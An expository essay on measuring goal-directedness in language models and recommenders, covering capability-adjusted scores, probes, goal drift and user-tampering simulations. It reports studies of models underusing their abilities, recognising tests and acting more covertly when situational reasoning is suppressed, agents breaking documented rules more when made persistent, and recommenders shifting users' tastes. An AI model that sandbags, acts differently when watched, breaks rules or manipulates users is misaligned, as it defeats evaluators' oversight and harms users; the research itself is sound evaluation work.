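A language model may do badly on a task because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability and fails to apply it. Only a failure to apply an ability is much evidence about goals. A weak chess player who thinks hard about every move is trying to win as much as a grandmaster is, and more than a grandmaster who plays carelessly. When a system does not adapt, the causal test does not show which explanation is right. MEG, which compares behaviour with chance, tends to give a low score in both cases.

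Four years after *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that adjusts for ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

> GD = (actual return − random return) / (return its abilities allow − random return)

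The return is the total reward on a task, averaged over many attempts. The random return is the return of a policy that chooses every action at random. The return that the model's abilities allow is the return it would get if it fully used them.

In a hypothetical case, a model achieves a return of 0.55 on a task where random behaviour would achieve 0.20 and the model's abilities would allow 0.70. Its capability-adjusted goal-directedness is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.70, so it achieved 70% of the improvement over chance that it was capable of. A second model that also achieved 0.55 but was incapable of more would score 1, the value for full goal-directedness. A score of 0 means that a model performed at chance level, and a negative score means that it did worse. A score above 1 means that the testers underestimated the model's abilities.

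### Stacking blocks

The actual and random returns are easy to measure, but the return that a model's abilities allow has to be estimated. Everitt and colleagues do this by breaking a task into subtasks and testing the model on each one. Their environment, Blocksworld, is a simulated table with 3 to 5 blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. The model acts by writing commands and can reason in writing before each one. When it measures a block, it receives the true height plus a random error, typically about 10% of the height. The instructions say that repeated measurements improve the estimate.

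| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite occasional random actions and distracting passages from Wikipedia | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
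| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All five |

In the information-gathering task, the researchers use subtask results to estimate what a model could achieve. First, the model estimates the height of a single block on its own, and the researchers record its errors over many attempts. A simulation then takes a set of blocks from the full task, adds one of these errors to each true height, and picks the two blocks that now appear tallest. In an invented example, the blocks are 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0 cm high and the errors are −0.8, +0.1 and +0.3 cm. The estimates are 8.2, 8.6 and 8.3 cm, so the simulation picks the two shorter blocks and gets a tower of 16.5 cm instead of 17.5 cm. The average over 10,000 simulations is the estimated return that the model's abilities allow.

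Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using 30 random seeds for each task and subtask. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the shortfall was too small to be sure of.

The shortfall was clearest in how often the models measured. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt at the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a worse tower than it could have because it didn't take them. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance.

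The scores also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers separately but did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their scores were lower.

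The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Ranking them by whether they rebuilt a 15-block tower after it collapsed, or by the median number of times they measured a single block, gave a similar order, with exceptions among the Gemini models. This consistency suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. But the tasks use the same blocks and share several subtasks, so a mistake in estimating one ability could shift several scores together.

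Everitt and colleagues also tested encouraging and discouraging prompts with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made it worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed below what its abilities allowed. One model on one task is too little to show how much prompts matter in general.

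### What can distort the score

If a model also holds back on the subtasks, testers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. For example, if the abilities of the model in the invented case above would really allow a return of 0.90, its score should be 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50 instead of 0.70. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks do. The drop in measuring fits this assumption, but it does not show that the models did their best on the subtasks.

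Testers can also overestimate what a model can do, because a model that can do each step of a task may not be able to combine them. *STaD* (2026) tested six models on three benchmarks and found that some could do every step in isolation but failed to apply the same knowledge in context. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models failed a combined problem after solving each of its steps. GPT-4o failed 49% of the time, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. Two DeepSeek models failed 41% and 31% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on language-model agents, describes the same pattern in agents that get most individual steps right. A model with this weakness would get a low score even if it used all its ability.

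Everitt and colleagues read their logs with this problem in mind. The models nearly always had the right general approach, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Difficulty in combining skills also does not easily explain why the models measured less, since a model that has measured a block once needs no new skill to measure it again. The measurement counts are therefore better evidence of unused ability than the scores.

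Everitt and colleagues left out attempts that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This was rare for the larger models, but it may have raised the smaller models' scores, because wandering off a task could itself be a sign of weak goal-directedness. Developers may have trained the models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those aims, so a low score for the assigned goal does not show that it has no goals.

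### Reasoning models

These results come from models from early 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but excluded them because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. No later study appears to have measured capability-adjusted goal-directedness in reasoning models, so it is unclear whether they make fuller use of their abilities than other models do.

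More recent experiments suggest that counting a model's checks would not be enough to measure its goal-directedness. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared agents at different settings for reasoning effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, Claude Sonnet 5 made an average of 6.6 checks at low effort and 12.3 at high effort on tasks it passed at both settings. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5. Higher effort also led agents to find existing answers more often, but neither this nor the extra checking reliably improved their results. An agent that finds a ready-made answer to the full task could score above 1 for goal-directedness, because it would do better than its performance on the subtasks predicts.

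A model's errors can also indicate how goal-directed it is. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides errors into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, including for frontier models. A model that steadily pursued some other goal would tend to make the same kind of mistake each time. High variance is therefore weak evidence against a hidden rival goal, and suggests behaviour that is poorly organised around any goal. Longer reasoning may not cause the higher variance, though, since models also tend to reason for longer about harder questions.

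### Does the behaviour look optimised for anything?

Everitt and colleagues measure progress towards a goal that the tester has chosen. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead whether a policy looks like the product of optimisation for some goal or other. They compare two ways of generating policies. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. The score for a policy is

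> G = P(policy | optimised for a random reward) / P(policy | picked at random)

If both kinds of policy are equally common initially, a policy's score equals p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that it came from the optimised group. Testers can train a classifier to estimate p, and an estimate of 0.9 gives a score of 9. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most situations, so a policy usually has to look many steps ahead to earn any reward.

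Xu and Rivera tested whether optimised policies could be told apart from random ones in 10,000 small random environments, each with 10 states and 4 possible actions, where a policy could always stay in its current state. They computed the best policy for half of the environments and assigned random policies to the other half. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed where it was, which optimised policies did less. The next most useful was how many other states it could reach. Combining features improved accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and a neural network did no better than a simple statistical model.

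Xu and Rivera link these clues to earlier work on power-seeking, which found that optimal policies tend to keep their options open. But the clues depend on rewards being scattered at random. A system whose goal is to keep things as they are would often stay put, and the classifier could mistake it for a system with no goal.

Nobody can list all the policies a language model might have, so Xu and Rivera used differences in training as a substitute. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model, on school maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on just one random token in each text, to imitate sparse reward. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. When they applied the classifier to models trained on a different set of maths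 problems, it rated those trained on one token as the most goal-directed, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token.

The classifier therefore generalised to new data, but it was detecting how much feedback the models had received. The ranking does not show that models trained on one token plan further ahead or pursue anything more consistently, so the method remains a proposal for language models.

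### Looking inside a model that navigates a grid

Another way to separate ability from goal-directedness is to check whether a model's mistakes make sense given how it represents its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square in grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The amount of wall varied, and the model received the whole grid as text.

The first test compared the model's moves with those of an optimal policy. On the smallest grids 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. The share was 100% on grids without internal walls and 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving up and to the right. Its wrong moves in the mazes could reflect either weak pursuit of the goal or confusion about where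 things were.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict information from a model's activations. Using activations from just before the model began to reason, one probe correctly predicted the contents of about 70% of squares. It was good at finding the model's position and the goal, though it often marked neighbouring squares as well. Its best guesses of these positions were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. It was much less reliable at identifying walls.

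The probe's predictions together form a map of the grid, which may contain the same errors as the model's own picture of it. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on this map and found that 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of about 58% were right on the map. They conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone could not have shown this. The method also does not require dividing the task into subtasks.

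The 58% is weaker evidence than it appears. A faithful copy of the model's beliefs should predict its moves at least as well as the real grid does, but the real grid accounted for about 87% of the moves, more than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the map loses information because it places the goal and the model each in a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier to justify almost any move. Some of the 58% could also be luck, since two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid. Comparing the decoded maps with randomly altered ones would show how much is luck.

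Other probes were designed to read the model's plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned. The probes predicted longer plans poorly. The best one got all of the next five moves right only 7% of the time, although guessing would do so only about 0.1% of the time.

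A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model stores its goal or how it uses it. It is still unclear whether the decoded map affects the model's choices, and the findings come from one fairly small model on one kind of task.

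### Goal drift over long tasks

The block and grid tasks are short, but many products work for hours and build up a long record of earlier steps. Goal drift is a system's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulation where a language model manages an investment fund. The model's goal, set in the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of the text), is either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. No stock serves both goals. During the simulation, the model receives news and messages that favour the other goal without ordering it to switch.

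Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation to test newer models. They calculated drift at each step as

> drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget

If an invented fund has 80% of its money in stocks that fit the goal and 20% in stocks that conflict with it, the drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 means that all the money is in the conflicting stocks.

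In the first experiment, the goal was profit and the messages raised environmental concerns. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models showed no drift or almost none. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had it continue for 10 more steps with the same instruction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Each experiment used 10 random seeds, and the results for most models varied considerably between runs.

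A model that buys profitable stocks for 30 steps may be pursuing profit or repeating its earlier actions. Both explanations predict the same purchases until the record contains purchases that oppose the goal, so the takeover separates them but the first experiment could not. Arike and colleagues had already found signs of such copying in older models. Putting a long stretch of meaningless text before the test caused little drift, but filling the record with meaningless replies by the model caused more. They call this comparison only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

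Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt partway through a run to replace the model's goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal, whereas the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new one. Some apparent drift was probably due to misunderstanding the prompt, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully after a takeover only when the prompt made clear that its budget included the stocks it already held.

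The results depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged them to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, all except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned goal. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, but the models may also have found one goal more acceptable than the other. Both simulations had only two goals, and the right choice was usually clear.

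The takeover results mean that a test at the start of a task can overstate how firmly a product holds to its goal. An assistant's specification sheet should therefore state how long the test lasts and what earlier work the assistant can see. But resistance to drift is not always desirable. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Making the agents more persistent raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3%.

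### Assigned goals and unprompted ones

All these tests except Xu and Rivera's measure start from an assigned goal, so even a high score doesn't show whether the model also has a goal of its own.

If a model abandons one assigned goal much more readily than its opposite under equal pressure, it may have a preference that the prompt did not supply. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports such an imbalance and names the model's values as one possible cause, along with pressure and the accumulated record. Arike and colleagues also found stronger drift in one direction, but they could not tell whether it came from the models' preferences or from some messages being more persuasive than others.

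Researchers can also let a model choose among goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people had kept pursuing a goal long after a better one became available. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, while other models ranged from one extreme to the other. The experimenters still set the overall task and supplied the options.

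The tests also cover a narrow range of environments. Blocks, grids, a simulated fund and a simulated hospital queue have little in common with most of what people ask a chatbot to do. Everitt and colleagues say that testers would ideally measure goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains before treating it as an established property that predicts behaviour elsewhere.

### When a model recognises the test

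A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, then asked each model questions such as whether a record came from an evaluation. They report the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

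Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what models can recognise, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The writing style of the model that produced a real-use record also affected how test-like the record seemed, so some of the cues are unrelated to testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts using the activations of all six models examined, but this difference need not affect what a model does.

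Experiments give conflicting results on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered activations linked to test awareness and found significant changes in behaviour, such as how often models complied with harmful requests, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested led to less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models wrote that they were being tested.

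The effect on capability-adjusted goal-directedness would depend on which tasks the model recognises as tests. A model might put less effort into stacking imaginary blocks than into a job someone needs done. Its score would be too low if it held back only on the full task, but too high if it held back only on the subtasks, because testers would then underestimate its ability. Holding back equally on both might leave the score almost unchanged, but the score would still reflect how the model behaves in tests.

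Testers can reduce the problem by building tasks from records of real use and measuring how easily the model recognises them. Li and colleagues recommend reporting that measurement alongside the results of safety tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

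## Classifying a recommender

Recommenders are in one way easier to classify than language models, because nobody gives them instructions and their developers have to write the training objective in code. But "recommender" covers at least three designs, which can be classified differently even when they show the same videos.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a click predictor with a sorting rule. The model learns from past records how likely each user is to click on each item, and a separate rule puts the most likely items at the top. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, calls such systems "greedy one-step models" and describes them as the traditional approach.

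The second design learns from immediate clicks on the items it recommends. The usual method is a bandit algorithm, which mostly shows items that have worked so far and occasionally tries one with few recorded clicks. It does not account for how today's recommendations affect later ones.

The third design trains on long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that is trained to shorten the time between a user's sessions, so that people open the app more often. Kuaishou has fully launched it. RecoMind has a shorter horizon, adding up predicted feedback only until the user leaves. In a live test on a video streaming platform, it increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%.

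An auditor has to check what a system learns to predict as well as which algorithm it uses. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Pinterest now uses in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. The method can train an ordinary predictor on what happens later in a session. It credits a post with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a click on it, and can give later ones less weight. The resulting ranker still predicts and sorts, but it ranks posts higher for what they lead to, so it belongs with the third design.

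### Two items over two days

An invented example shows the difference between short-sighted and far-sighted systems. On the first day, a system shows a user either item A or item B. The user clicks on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.5. Seeing B raises the next day's click rate from 0.6 to 0.9, while seeing A has no effect on it.

| Item shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total | Total if B does not affect tomorrow |
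|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A system that counts only today's clicks shows A, and one that counts both days shows B. If the tester removes B's effect on tomorrow and lets both systems retrain, the system that counts both days switches to A, and the other keeps showing A.

The tester can also set tomorrow's click rate to 0.9 whichever item the user saw. A is then worth 1.5 and B 1.4, so the far-sighted system again switches to A. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it had been showing B in order to raise tomorrow's click rate.

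Long-term training doesn't guarantee this result, because such systems usually give later rewards less weight than immediate ones. If a click tomorrow is worth a fraction g of a click today, B is the better choice only when 0.5 + 0.9g is greater than 0.6 + 0.6g, or when g is above one third. A system with a lower g will show A, so in this example it behaves the same as a short-sighted one.

### Running the three tests

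The intentional-stance test needs more than one kind of user. If everyone reacts to B in the same way, a system that always shows B gets the maximum MEG for today's clicks, because MEG treats reliably missing a goal like reliably achieving it. So suppose that B has its lasting effect on only half of the users, and that the system can tell which half. The short-sighted system shows everyone A. The far-sighted system shows B to the users it affects and A to the others. These are the MEG scores for the invented case, in nats:

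| System | Clicks today | Clicks over both days |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Far-sighted | 0 | 0.69 |

Each system gets the maximum score for its own target. The 0.05 arises because always showing A does slightly worse over two days than choosing at random.

The tester still needs a rival explanation to compare with the goal. The rule "sort by today's predicted click rate" predicts the short-sighted system perfectly, so assuming a goal would not improve the predictions, and the system counts as a tool. The same rule mispredicts half of the far-sighted system's choices. A sceptic could reply that "sort by predicted clicks over both days" predicts them all, and RecoMind does pick the item with the highest predicted long-run reward. The intentional-stance test offers no good way to answer this objection, because the rule and the goal are the same hypothesis in different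 words.

The causal test can separate even the two short-sighted designs. Suppose the tester gives A a dull thumbnail that lowers its click rate to 0.4. After retraining, both the click predictor and the bandit switch to B. The tester then flips a coin to decide which item each user sees, whatever the system chose. The click predictor still learns from the records that people click more on B, so it still puts B first. Because it wasn't responding to the effects of its own ranking, it is a tool with respect to today's clicks. The bandit credits each click to its own choice, and both choices now lead to the same click rate, so it loses its preference for B, which makes it an agent with respect to today's clicks.

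The difference between the bandit and the predictor depends on one field in the bandit's log. If that field records the item the user actually saw, the bandit will go on preferring B, as the predictor does. An engineer could therefore turn an agent into a tool by changing what that field records.

The causal test also gives a different result from MEG for the far-sighted system, which MEG scored 0 for today's clicks. If the tester raises A's click rate today to 0.9, A is worth 1.5 over the two days and the system switches to it. Today's clicks are part of its reward, so it pursues them. MEG did not detect this because today's click rates never varied in the choices the tester observed.

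Capability-adjusted goal-directedness works poorly for recommenders, since nobody can ask a ranker to attempt a subtask. In the original two-day example, random choice earns 0.55 clicks today. A short-sighted system earns 0.6 and scores 1, while a far-sighted system that can predict today's clicks equally well earns 0.5 and scores −1. Over both days, the far-sighted system scores 1, but the formula fails for the short-sighted one. If the short-sighted system has no data about tomorrow, its abilities allow only 1.2 clicks, which is less than the 1.3 that random choice earns. Its score is then (1.2 − 1.3) / (1.2 − 1.3) = 1, the full score for pursuing two-day clicks, even though it has no information about that outcome.

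Retention needs its own test, because a company may train a recommender on something that only predicts retention. Wang and colleagues chose their training signals by studying people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of two weeks. About 4% of them then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saves and deep exploration predicted this change, while light browsing across many topics predicted the opposite once they controlled for how much people had seen. They link deeper actions to longer sessions and quicker returns, but acknowledge that these results are observational, so saves may partly reflect which people would have come back anyway.

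A ranker trained on saves would keep promoting items that people are likely to save even if saves no longer led people to return, at least until its engineers chose another signal. It would be an agent with respect to saves but a tool with respect to retention. Cai's system is a better candidate for agency with respect to retention, because its reward depends directly on how soon people return.

### What repeated retraining adds

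The process that chooses between versions of a frozen click predictor can account for the next day's clicks, even though the predictor itself cannot learn about them. Suppose one version of a ranker shows A and another, through an accident of training, shows B. A company that compares them for one day keeps the first version, by 0.6 to 0.5, but one that compares them for two days keeps the second, by 1.4 to 1.2. Neither version predicts the next day's clicks, yet repeating the two-day comparison would favour rankers that raise them.

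Companies run long comparisons between versions of a recommender. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest test that ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, and measured how often people returned to posts they had saved. Selecting the winning version is part of the deployed system if software does it automatically, but not if engineers weigh the results and decide, although the effect on users could be identical.

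In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what such an outer loop can do. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data, as when a recommender changes its users. An incentive to cause this shift is "hidden" if the algorithm doesn't act on it.

In one experiment, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses one point in the next round, much as showing A gains 0.1 clicks today and loses 0.3 tomorrow. A learner whose objective covers only the current round should defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even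 though each one's objective still covered only the current round.

Moving learners between copies of the game, so that none benefited from its own earlier moves, returned cooperation to near its usual level in most settings. With ten learners and selection after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

A short-sighted learner can come to behave the same way without any outer loop. In three of five runs, one such learner using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, settled on cooperating because it confused correlation with cause. The two-day example shows how this can happen if we extend it to many days and assume that showing B raises the next day's click rate by 0.3 for either item. When the system shows B nearly every day, B gets about 0.8 clicks a day, and when it shows A nearly every day, A gets about 0.6. A learner that pools data from both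 periods and has no record of the previous day's item will rate B higher, even though A would get 0.1 more on any given day.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a small news site where seeing a type of article increased a reader's interest in it, and readers used the site more when its top story appealed to them. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers more. Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra change appeared only when they were right more than 60% of the time. Moving learners between copies did not work well here. Because Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, the experiment shows that selection can amplify such influence but doesn't measure how much of it exists on a real site.

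### Changed preferences as a means or a side effect

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines tampering by a comparison like the one in the two-day example. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not change preferences.

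A Q-learning system learned to recommend articles by training on five invented users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each run it made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance.

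For users on either side, the system spent roughly the first quarter of a run finding out which way they leaned. It mostly showed them articles from the opposing side in the second quarter, and from their own side after that. It could not polarise the centrist, so it recommended centrist articles to that user. A much simpler policy, which chose at random for the first third of a run and then stuck with the best source, scored a similar total, but repeated training kept producing the polarising policy.

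*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders in a simulation. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. The table gives the value of the items users chose, measured by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

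| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes, and that real settings may differ.

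The short-sighted recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction but less strongly, even though its objective did not reward preparing for later choices. This supports a common reply to worries about manipulation, that changed preferences may be a side effect of recommendation rather than a means to an end. Kenton and colleagues draw the same line between incidental and directed influence. A hypothetical item C might get clicks with probability 0.7 and also make users fond of conspiracy videos. A short-sighted system shows C because 0.7 is more than 0.6, and it would still show C if C had no effect on tastes.

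The user may be no better off if the change in their tastes is a side effect rather than a means to an end, but the remedies differ. Making a system short-sighted removes its incentive to change tastes as a means but does nothing about side effects. Krueger and colleagues note that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prevent it. A penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues used applies to the shift in tastes itself, whatever caused it.

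A far-sighted system's influence on tastes can also be a side effect. Item B might raise tomorrow's clicks because it gives people a taste for cooking, or because it is the first half of a two-part film. To find out which, the tester can remove cooking videos from tomorrow's feed and let the system retrain. If the system then stops showing B, the new taste was a means to more clicks, but if it keeps showing B, B was raising clicks in some other way.

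All three studies of influence are simulations. The company papers do report evidence from live platforms, but it concerns behaviour. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024, with a randomly chosen 20% of users. A system trained on the long-term value of the relationship between users and video makers raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Because users were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the system changed how often people came back, but neither figure measures their tastes or opinions. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which online content changed people's moods, beliefs and preferences, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences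 occurs in practice.

### Verdicts and the access an auditor needs

These are the verdicts to expect for each design with its ordinary retraining included.

| Design | Clicks today | Retention | Users' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click predictor with a sorting rule | Tool | Tool | Tool, though it may change them as a side effect |
| Learner from immediate clicks | Agent, if it credits clicks to its own choices | Tool | Tool, though it may change them as a side effect |
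| System trained on long-term engagement | Agent, if its reward includes them | Agent, if its reward depends on people returning | Agent, with preferences as a means, if it chooses differently once they stop affecting its reward |

Automatic selection between versions can make either of the first two designs more like the third, so an auditor of any recommender needs to know how the company chooses which version to keep and how long it waits before choosing. For a click predictor, the auditor could probably get the other information needed from the sorting rule's code, the training labels and a sample of the logs.

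For the other two designs, logs are not enough, and the auditor needs to run experiments that few companies would volunteer for. The company would have to change what some users see and retrain a separate copy of the system on their responses. To test for retention, the experiment would have to run for weeks. To test for preferences, the auditor would also need a measure of taste that does not come from clicks, such as a survey. Ideally, another group of users would receive random recommendations, to show how tastes change without the recommender.

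Testing in a simulator would take fewer resources. RecoMind already trains in one, which Pinterest built from its existing predictor of user feedback. An auditor could ask for a second copy of RecoMind, trained in a version of the simulator where earlier recommendations do not affect later feedback, and compare the two policies, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition requires. The reliability of the result would depend on how closely the simulated users matched real ones. In one of Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a far-sighted recommender's total over three measures was 7.17 when estimated with a learned model of the users, but 3.36 when measured with the users themselves. Even so, its total under the model was lower than the penalised version's. RecoMind's simulator also stops when the user leaves the site, so it could reveal an incentive to prolong a visit but not an incentive to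 change what the user will want a month later.

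## Classifying a chatbot

A text-only chatbot without access to other software is clearly a tool if classified by its output channel, because it can only give answers. Whether it is goal-directed is harder to settle, partly because "chatbot" can refer to three different systems built around the same kind of network.

The simplest system to consider is the pretrained text predictor, a network that has learned from a large body of human writing which words are likely to come next. Shanahan (2022) points out in *Talking About Large Language Models* that such a network does not hold conversations by itself. A question run together with its answer is unusual in print, but plays and film scripts, in which named speakers take turns, are common. Developers therefore put a hidden passage before the user's question. The passage introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI and gives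 a few sample exchanges, so that the most likely continuation is an answer.

The trained assistant is the same network after people have rated its replies and developers have adjusted it to produce more of what the raters liked. The instructed assistant is a trained assistant with a standing instruction to achieve something in the conversation, such as a sale or a donation.

### Fluent text and its rival explanations

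The intentional-stance test compares a goal with a rival explanation, and with chatbots a tester can easily misjudge both.

People see goals in text too readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Slight cues can trigger it. People who watched a short film of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and escape, and users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with understanding because of superficial cues. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever think language models are different, because the impression of understanding soon fades with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with a modern model. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that even perfect consistency would not show that the impression is correct.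 Better dialogue might only strengthen the illusion.

Developers train chatbots to produce fluent text, so a chatbot is equally likely to be fluent whether or not it has a goal. Its fluency therefore doesn't change the odds that it has one.

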